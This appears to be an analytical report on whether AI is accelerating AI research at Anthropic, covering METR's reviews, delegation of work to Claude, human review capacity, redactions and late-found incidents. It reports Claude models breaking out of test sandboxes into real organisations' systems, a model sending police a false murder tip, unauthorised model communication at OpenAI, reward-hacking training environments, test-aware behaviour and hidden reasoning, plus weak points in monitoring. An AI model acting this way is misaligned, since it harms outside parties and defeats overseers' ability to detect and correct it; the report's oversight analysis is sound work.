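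Unreleased models' scores strongly supported the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz observes that the public models alone could show a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and an otherwise unchanged pace. Claude Opus 4.7, the next model Anthropic released, was back near the old trend. Adding the newer internal models makes a one-off jump less plausible. It also raised the estimated acceleration to about 1.9x, from about 1.7x in the system card of one of Anthropic's Haiku models and "at least" 1.5x in that of Opus 5.5 some weeks before. An outsider using only public information in the summer could therefore have reached the wrong answer despite careful reasoning.

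Comparing two periods cannot show whether the pace is still rising. The fast-takeoff scenario requires progress to keep accelerating, whereas slow change is compatible with a one-time increase to a new steady rate. One year of data from one company, on tests where its best models already score near the maximum, is consistent with both. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR looked for obstacles and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. The tests consist largely of tasks with clear answers, and METR was uncertain how far the gains extend to other kinds of work.

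### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80% of it. Taken literally, this means that if Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier pace. METR called the estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

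The cause of the acceleration seems to have changed over time. METR thought that factors other than AI probably played a large role at the start, in late 2025, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". The acceleration METR described therefore came mostly from people working with AI.

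Cotra estimates how much faster those people must be working. A model's capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so the growth rates of the two add. If compute keeps growing as before and software normally supplies half of all progress, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If software normally supplies two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Because the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x.

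Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so extra labour alone brings diminishing gains. Cotra assumes that labour and the compute for experiments matter about equally:

software progress ∝ (labour × experiment compute)^0.5

If experiment compute grows only as fast as usual, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, so a 2x to 3x speed-up requires 4x to 9x as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months, maintaining the higher pace would require an even larger uplift. Cotra's rough guess is 10x, which she notes is surprisingly close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported.

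The agreement is weaker support than it looks. The 12x comes from the kind of self-report that METR had criticised in May, and the 10x depends on the assumption that compute for experiments did not grow unusually fast. Tadepalli challenged that assumption at the end of November. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he argues that a company whose researchers suddenly have many more experiments to run has a strong incentive to give them more compute. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

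software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

The exponents on labour and experiment compute add up to one, so if both inputs grow by a factor of 2 to 3 beyond their normal growth, software progress speeds up by the same factor, without requiring anyone to work ten times as fast. After accounting for the extra compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%.

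METR's finding about training compute does not settle how much of the acceleration came from extra compute, because a company can use more compute for experiments without using more to train its main models. The dispute is also partly about how to assign credit. If Anthropic gave its researchers more compute because AI had made them more productive, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. The distinction matters more for forecasts, because cheaper and better AI labour might keep compounding, while extra compute has to come from a limited supply of chips.

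### What readers have to take on trust

METR had access to far more evidence in November than in May, but could publish less of it. Anthropic could have blocked publication of the May review entirely, yet it removed nothing. For the November assessment, METR controlled its methods and conclusions and could disclose where redactions affected them. It reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

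METR published a table of what it had seen but could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, this included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can examine the AECI result and dispute its assumptions, but the broader judgment that the pace has about doubled rests only partly on that result and partly on measures they cannot see. To assess the claim that AI caused most of the current acceleration, they have some interview remarks and the staff polls, but Cotra notes that METR's actual reasons are redacted. The analysis of bottlenecks is also missing, so readers have to trust METR that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration.

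Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. That may be true, since METR singled out the redacted evidence as the most informative. But METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to put it together. Full publication would let others check the reasoning, but they might still disagree about what the evidence shows.

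Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive. Outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic was protecting trade secrets and how much it was trying to avoid speeding up AI development, because withholding a technique that would help competitors does both. METR reported the explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". It also admitted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

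### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic defines a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To reach it, according to Cotra, the company must observe or expect overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. The doubling must also plausibly result from AI automating that research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

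In early November, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Companies use such filings to warn of what could happen, so the phrase commits Anthropic to little. Still, it went further than the August statement that research had not yet doubled in speed.

Cotra argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She reads METR as finding that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, which meets the first condition, and that AI was probably the main reason for the current pace, which meets the second. The definition's wording helps her case, because it requires only that Anthropic "expect" the doubling and that the link to AI be plausible. Even on Tadepalli's estimate, AI would account for a substantial share.

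The first condition is harder to establish. METR's baseline is the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy uses the *fastest* sustained rate before AI mattered much. If Anthropic progressed unusually slowly during METR's baseline period, the true ratio could be well below 2. The policy also concerns overall capabilities, whereas METR measured well-specified tasks. The AECI figure of 1.9x, with alternatives down to 1.1x, is not enough by itself to show that a company has passed 2x.

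Cotra's conclusion is a fair reading of METR's overall judgment, but the public evidence alone does not establish it. METR's staff, who also saw the non-public evidence, considered anything from 1.3x to 3x possible. The difference between 1.9x and 2.1x matters little for assessing danger. It matters mainly because Anthropic has written a threshold into its policy and decides for itself when it has met it.

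### Other companies

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. Outsiders have weaker evidence about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and most of it concerns what the companies' models can do rather than how much AI helped build them.

The field as a whole was speeding up before METR began its work. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, of which o1 was OpenAI's first. A new training method like the one used for reasoning models can speed up progress at every company that adopts it, even if people did all the research behind it.

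METR's figure of 1.4x for all developers also suggests that progress has sped up less at other companies than at Anthropic, but the figure may be too low. Anthropic has no access to its competitors' unreleased models, so the record for other companies presumably includes only models they have released. Anthropic's own unreleased models raised the estimate for Anthropic and made a lasting acceleration look more likely. Unreleased models at OpenAI or Google could provide the same evidence, but outsiders can't see them.

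In September 2026, *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reported two separate disclosures in one week from leading AI companies that AI was increasingly building its next version. Mowshowitz considers METR's findings consistent with what both OpenAI and Anthropic had been telling the public. Such statements can show that AI does more of the work, but outsiders need comparable scores over time to estimate the pace of progress, and some account of what else changed to estimate AI's share in it.

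Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough computing power can run and test the models. Outsiders can therefore examine these models more closely than most American ones. But the weights contain no record of how the researchers worked, and a company may improve quickly because of AI assistance, more compute, or what it has learned from others' methods and model outputs.

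## How much work is handed to AI, and how much of it people check

By August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebases, the software that runs its products and systems. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the company did not think AI had doubled the speed of its research.

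Coding is only part of research, which explains some of the difference. Some delegated work also saves no time, because nobody would otherwise have done it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of software error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years. If nobody would have spent four years on the fixes, they raised Claude's share of the work without speeding up any project already under way.

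A company can also gain a lot by delegating very little. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally have taken people two to three days. The task was a tiny part of the company's work that week.

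The difference matters most for a gradual loss of control, which could happen without research speeding up much. To judge how far delegation has gone, an outsider would need to know what share of the work AI does, how long it works without human direction, which systems it can access, how much of its output people review, and who makes the decisions. Of these, companies have said the most about AI's share of the work.

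### The share of work

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. Anthropic's leaders have put the figure at 90% or more, but their count includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably an underestimate, because the company cannot trace all of Claude's code and because other software, not people, generated some of the remaining lines. The August phrase "large majority" is too vague to show whether the share had risen since May.

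In September Anthropic published a broader measure, summed up in the title of Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The Chinese technology outlet ITHome (2026) describes how the company arrived at the number. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude investigated how much AI took part in each kind of work, and a separate Claude grader placed the results on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

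*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in October, compared the hours that interactive AI agents worked with the hours that employees worked.

| What is counted at Anthropic | Date | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of merged production code that Claude wrote | May 2026 | More than 80% |
| AI R&D work in which Claude at least collaborates | August 2026 | More than 90% |
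| AI R&D work that Claude leads | August 2026 | About 26%, up from under 1% in February |
| AI R&D work that Claude does with full autonomy | August 2026 | None |
| Hours worked by interactive agents | August 2026 | 6 for every employee hour |

These figures can all be true. Claude can write nearly all the code for a project that a person leads, and one employee can run several agents at once, so six agent hours do not replace six hours of human work. The most striking change is the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, but it depends on where the grader draws the line between collaborating and leading. If many tasks were just below that line in February, a modest improvement could have moved them across it. Outsiders cannot regrade the tasks, because the tasks come from internal records.

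Other statements name a use without giving any quantity. According to the August risk report, as quoted by Axios, Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 and Model 2 "heavily", which could mean use by a few teams or by the whole company. Of the uses Anthropic named, data generation deserves the most detail, because a model that writes training data helps shape its successors. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model could poison that data.

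OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases has a similar gap. It could mean that Codex read error messages and suggested repairs, or that it had the much larger role of changing the settings and restarting the run itself.

### Unsteered runs and access

METR found that the tasks Mythos Preview completes about half the time would take a skilled person at least 16 hours. This figure doesn't measure how long people leave the model alone. The model may finish such a task much sooner, and its users may check on it every ten minutes.

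Anthropic has published a few examples of long runs. In one safety-research project, a group of Claude agents working in parallel spent a combined 800 hours on the task. In the cybersecurity tests that later caused trouble, single runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. These examples show that Anthropic sometimes lets a model work for more than a day, but not how often it does this in everyday research.

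The company has also reported that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often. Claude may be making fewer mistakes, or people may be paying less attention. Anthropic's success rates seem to support the first explanation, since Claude succeeded 76% of the time on the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another Claude judged those sessions, and it counted a session as a success only if the agent clearly did the job without needing corrections. If both the user and the judge missed a mistake, the session would count as a success.

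Companies have said less about what their agents can access. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic wrote that by early April its use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional access controls and monitoring. It then reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. Some automated accounts therefore had such access, but readers cannot tell from this how many did or whether AI agents used them. Mowshowitz writes that in one of the lapses Anthropic disclosed in August, agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and unrestricted.

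Anthropic staff relied heavily on Model 2, which had not been through the company's full set of predeployment tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic reviews models before internal use, but a model it never plans to sell can do important work with less testing than a product would get.

### What people check

Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many instead build tools to keep track of what the agents are doing.

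Code review is under the same pressure. If a team had just enough time to read all its code in 2024 and now merges eight times as much, as Anthropic's typical engineer does, it could read only an eighth of it with the same time and care. Covering the rest would take longer hours, faster reading or automated review. Anthropic has Claude review proposed changes before they are merged, and has estimated that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat website.

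People check only a small part of what Anthropic's AI agents do. ITHome reports that the agents made more than a billion decisions in August, that automated checks flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and that about 50 of those, the highest-priority ones, went to human reviewers. That is one flagged transcript in 2,000. Most of the flagged transcripts may well be harmless, but whether reviewing 50 a week is enough depends on how well the automated checks choose them, and outsiders cannot test that.

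People can also review something and still get it wrong. Anthropic trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in artificial environments and earns rewards for success. By spring 2026 the company was producing these environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, some because they were broken and some because a model could earn the reward by cheating. Staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. A count of the warnings people had reviewed would have included the ones they wrongly dismissed.

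Anthropic does not say in these accounts what share of its merged code a person reads. It also gives no such figure for changes to the systems that train its models, which Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose.

### Who decides

Two companies where AI writes 90% of the code could differ greatly in how much of the research people still direct. At one, researchers might choose each experiment, study the results and decide what to try next. At the other, AI might propose the experiments and interpret the results, while a manager approves a weekly summary. Some lines of code also matter far more than others, such as the debugging setting that crashed thousands of jobs.

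In Anthropic's safety-research project, AI agents designed every experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between how well the weak model did on its own and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in about a week. AI did nearly all of the work, measured by hours or by experiments run. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which determined what counted as success. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and no one could have learned that from the scoring rules alone.

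Anthropic has tried to measure judgment more directly. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive turn and asked its models to suggest a better next step. A Claude judge that knew how each session had ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude could therefore often help a researcher who was going wrong, but it would often have made a good decision worse.

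The test does not measure how often researchers simply accept what Claude proposes. Anthropic says that people still choose the goals, and its staff mostly describe their work that way. But one employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". People can still have formal authority over decisions when they no longer follow the work closely enough to decide well.

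### The incidents Anthropic found late

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar events. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic went through 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, which made up three incidents, Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

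The earliest incident happened in April. Anthropic found all three within a day of starting to look, so the evidence had been in its files for up to three months. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

The July search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic came across the transcripts in August while assembling material for an investigation by METR. It then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, found no other case as serious, and disclosed the January case in September.

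In July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude had treated the real systems as part of a simulation. In September it concluded that Claude had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and been reckless, and that the company's July report had relied too heavily on Claude's account of what it believed.

All four incidents occurred in tests built by an outside partner, so they are not examples of delegated research going wrong. Anthropic says its earlier work on monitoring internal agents largely left out evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Its monitoring of everyday internal use was also partial. Anthropic extended monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading models as agents only after the July incidents.

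Another late discovery involved a much weaker model. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in their records, marked as spam. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that they criticised the company for taking two months to report it. Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the tip was sent.

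Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after telling the police. The paper described other cases in which Claude had acted in ways it should not have on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. The company judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins. These cases therefore do not contradict the result of its September search, which had ruled out only further incidents as bad as the four.

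### Casar's unanswered questions

On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic about the break-ins, and the company replied two weeks later. In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that it had not fully answered most of his questions. He had asked how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container, and whether Anthropic had told the government, the people affected or the public. He had also asked which internal systems a compromised model could reach. These questions concern delegated work more directly than anything in the July disclosure.

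Casar also asked which models, tests and dates the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. A week after his second letter, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, so a yes based on the July search would have been wrong. The lack of an answer could therefore mean that Anthropic knew things it preferred not to tell Congress, or that it did not know the answer.

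Casar argued that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic started looking because of a competitor's disclosure, which supports his point, though it calls the search proactive and did find the break-ins before any victim complained. Mowshowitz similarly asks how sure Anthropic can be, after missing these runs, that it would notice serious misbehaviour, a claim on which its case that its models are safe partly rests.

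Information can also fail to spread within a company. Casar cites OpenAI's admission that in late May one of its teams saw models communicating without authorisation, but that nobody escalated the matter. An official statement from OpenAI in June could therefore have been sincere and still have left out something its employees had seen.

### What late discovery does to a reported figure

Late discovery affects some numbers more than others. The share of code that Claude writes comes from records that a company keeps automatically, though missing attributions make it somewhat too low. A count of harmful or unauthorised actions depends on someone looking in the right place and recognising what they see, so it is only a minimum for the records searched and the kind of event sought.

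Rare events are especially easy to miss when a company checks only a sample, as Anthropic generally did with its evaluations. Six bad runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If reviewers had examined a random 1% of the runs and recognised every problem they saw, they would have had about a 6% chance of finding at least one of the six (1 − 0.99^6). With a 10% sample, the chance would have been about 47%. A report of no incidents in such a sample would have been accurate, but it would have given almost no reassurance about the rest of the runs.

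Delays in finding incidents also distort trends. The January break-in took about seven months to surface, and the earliest of the others took about three. If such delays are typical, recent months will always look better than they were, and an apparent fall in incidents may only reflect cases nobody has found yet. Better monitoring has the opposite effect, because a company that looks harder will report more incidents even if its models behave no worse. Anthropic has been looking harder since July, so its figures from before and after July are not comparable.

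Conclusions drawn from the counts have the same problem. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 in its February risk report, it did not know that an early version had broken into outside systems the month before. In August, after transcripts of the recent incidents had been found, the company cited those incidents when it raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

Outside reviews can have the same gaps. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal version of that report, so they had no independent way to find incidents that Anthropic had missed. METR saw extensive other non-public data for its November review, but that review covered the risks from automated research, not incidents of this kind. The January break-in came to light because Anthropic had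 to gather the underlying transcripts for METR to examine.

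## What companies publish about themselves, and what they leave out

The public may learn what a company knows about its models late, in a vaguer form, or not at all. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, when told to, was much better than earlier models at carrying out a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably less good at this than the published result suggested. Outsiders know about the correction because METR included it in a list of minor disagreements in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The correction made METR slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

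A fact like this becomes public only if someone puts it in a document and the company publishes that document without redacting the fact. Readers can usually see where something was redacted, but if the writers never included a fact, readers have no sign that it is missing.

### System cards and risk reports

Anthropic publishes a system card each time it releases a model and plans to publish a risk report every three to six months. In its February 2026 report, the first under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic assessed its security controls and safeguards as well as its models.

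A company that publishes system cards only when it releases a model never has to write one for a model it keeps internal, even if its staff use it heavily. Regular risk reports can cover such models, but they go out of date between issues. Anthropic's February risk report focused on Opus 4.6, which the company called its most capable model and the one its staff used most. That same month, staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview, which was far more capable. The public first heard about it in late March, when Fortune reported on draft material in an unsecured Anthropic data store and the company confirmed that it was testing the model. Anthropic published a system card for the model in April and its next risk report in August.

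The August report runs to 186 pages and covers events only up to 15 July, a month before its publication. Its analysis of misalignment focuses on Mythos 5 and Model 2 and covers Anthropic's other models more briefly. This was the first time Anthropic had focused such an analysis partly on a model it did not plan to release, and outsiders might not otherwise have known that Model 2 existed.

A cut-off date gives writers and reviewers a fixed set of facts to analyse, but it also adds to the delay. If reports come out every six months and each covers events up to a month before publication, an event the day after a cut-off may not appear in a risk report for seven months. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police three days after the August report's cut-off, and the public learned of it in October only because Anthropic disclosed it separately. Anthropic doesn't apply the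 cut-off rigidly, though, and took account of break-ins it had discovered in late July when it wrote the August report.

### What Anthropic redacts, and why

Anthropic gives two main reasons for redacting its reports: some details could help people misuse its models, and others are commercially sensitive. The first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. It assessed the risk that a misaligned model would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic produced the report as practice for obligations it might later take on.

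METR received both the full and redacted versions of Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report, and Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR described small redactions covering how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. Competitors could plausibly have used these details. METR found that Anthropic had marked every redaction in the public text and had struck a reasonable balance between secrecy and openness.

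One redacted fact that mattered to METR's conclusions was Anthropic's estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4 compared with an earlier model. The estimate helped rule out a dramatic jump in ability, and METR suggested that Anthropic summarise it for the public. The final report stated that Anthropic had shared an estimate with METR but left out the figure. METR thought this appropriate, but it couldn't directly verify the figure, so readers had to trust METR's reading of a calculation that only Anthropic could check.

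Anthropic made five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report that METR reviewed in early 2026, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR judged that publishing the redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and added little to public understanding of the risk, though the company could have released part of one passage with little downside. It also found that one of the four intellectual-property redactions covered material that was commercially sensitive but not intellectual property.

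Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and some of what it told METR does not appear in the report. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for any that might reward a model for seeking power, but the scan had failed on 4% of them. Staff then did a basic check of those environments by hand, which reassured METR enough to downgrade its objection from significant to minor. METR assessed whether the five redactions were appropriate, but not whether it was appropriate for Anthropic to leave out the information it had shared only privately.

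Readers of the February risk report know even less about one of its appendices, because Anthropic redacted the whole of it, including the title.

Many facts that would help outsiders judge whether a fast takeoff has begun would also help competitors. Charnock and colleagues point out that how a company divides its computing power between internal and public models could reveal its research strategy, or even a training run long before release. News that one company had moved much of its computing power to internal research could also push rivals to do the same. A detailed account of how staff use models could reveal valuable working methods. These are reasonable grounds for some secrecy, but Charnock and colleagues note that a company may also want to avoid the criticism or regulatory attention that could come from admitting its models work with little human oversight. Readers can't tell from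 a blacked-out passage which motive was behind it, so it matters whether anyone outside the company has read the full text.

In 2025 and early 2026, METR had read the material withheld from the public and could tell the public that little of importance was missing. It could not say that in November, when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the speed of research.

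### METR's reviews, from October 2025 to October 2026

METR spent about ten weeks on the pilot report. It asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that the company had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce its dangerous abilities, and that nobody was withholding important information about what the model could do. METR could not publish the answers. To check for misrepresentation, it also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers, but it had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

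METR's questions led Anthropic to correct a mistake. Companies watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published more about the problem in a system card. Outsiders would not have learned this from a fuller original draft, because Anthropic did not know it yet.

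METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, though it thought Opus 4 might be able to act on misaligned motives without writing anything suspicious. This did not worry METR much, partly because the model's abilities were so limited. Anthropic had found that Opus 4 often made clear errors when it worked alone for more than tens of minutes.

METR next reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR (2026) published separate reviews of the versions dated 11 February and 3 March. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it raised two major objections. The model might behave better when it recognised that it was in a test, which would weaken the results of Anthropic's alignment tests. Anthropic also had little evidence of what the model could *not* do, and relied mainly on a small staff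 survey. One of the report's main claims was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR recorded its view of this claim as "uncertain".

METR had also seen minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR agreed with the conclusion of the February risk report's section on automated research, but found that the section did not adequately support it.

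On 20 October 2026, METR published its review of the section on misalignment in the August report. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found Anthropic's evidence far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

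Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could therefore have overestimated a safeguard that will matter more as models improve, and they cannot judge by how much because they have not seen the examples. Charnock and colleagues also mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

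METR agreed with Anthropic each time, but some of its reasons apply less well to newer models. Opus 4's tens-of-minutes limit on task length helped reassure METR, but Mythos Preview can complete some tasks that would take a skilled person 16 hours or more. Weeks of uneventful public use supported the verdict on Opus 4.6, but Anthropic never released Model 2 to the public. If the remaining limits on capability also disappear, the case for low risk will depend on safeguards and alignment training, where METR found the evidence weakest.

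### Access on the company's terms

Anthropic invited these reviews and could influence what METR published. METR reviewed the pilot report under a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic check the text for confidential information before publication. Anthropic asked for no changes. For the October 2026 review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after hearing from the company, and say none of these changes altered a conclusion.

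The company also decides what a reviewer can examine. In 2025, METR read internal material, asked follow-up questions and spoke to staff. A year later, the models were much more capable, but Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal version of the risk report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. They had started under terms that predated Anthropic's announcement of broader access for independent evaluators, and they expected later reviews to follow different terms.

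Outside reviews also arrive late. METR published this one 97 days after the August report's cut-off, and its review of the section on automated research 113 days after the cut-off. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 in the meantime. Outside findings about the July models could still reveal weaknesses in the company's methods, but they came too late to guide decisions about how it first used those models internally.

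In September 2026 Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access to Anthropic similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

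Gyges is right that METR has no power to make Anthropic do anything. The charge that METR depends on Anthropic is harder to assess. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's surveys, tests and monitoring, which a captured reviewer would have had reason to avoid. But in every one of these reviews, METR agreed that the overall risk was low or very low. Nobody has yet seen METR tell Anthropic that a model was too dangerous to keep using, or seen how the company would respond.

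Outsiders could judge a reviewer better if they could see the evidence behind its verdict. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that seeing the evidence matters more at present than checking whether companies' safety claims are true, because most of those claims are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra often talks to researchers at AI companies who read other companies' system cards and risk reports to learn how they train and monitor models. These documents would generally be more useful with more detail. Scientists outside the industry are worse off, since they can't ask a coworker to fill the gaps.

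METR's publications have gaps too. When it investigated the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face, it published its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the incident about as well as she can. Readers of METR's November assessment of Anthropic can't interpret its findings as well as METR can, because the report has many redactions.

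### The case for voluntary reports

Anthropic has published damaging facts that outsiders were unlikely to discover. In the August report, it disclosed that it had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. It also disclosed that it had put a good deal of grading pressure on models' written reasoning, the same problem that METR's questions had uncovered in 2025. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of the reports, but by August he was grateful for them and wrote that Anthropic had revealed much that it did not have to.

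The report also included the disclosure that The Next Web considered most serious. In May 2025 Anthropic began releasing models with filters that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those filters did not run on the company's 133 million contractor chats. A company that cared only about its reputation would probably not have disclosed an eleven-month gap it had already closed.

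These admissions make it less likely that Anthropic writes its reports purely as publicity. They don't show that the reports are complete, because a company can admit several embarrassing lapses and still hide a worse one. Mowshowitz viewed the August report favourably on the condition that Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst. Anthropic also chose when to disclose. The public learned about the contractor chats four months after the filters had started working. Anthropic found the January break-in in August but did not disclose it until 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had first widened its search for similar cases, which is a relatively good reason for delay.

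Anthropic can also change its own reporting rules. In its August report, it listed changes since February to the dates its reports cover, how it redacts them, and how it governs and reviews them. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of a risk report, but had not done so when the August report came out.

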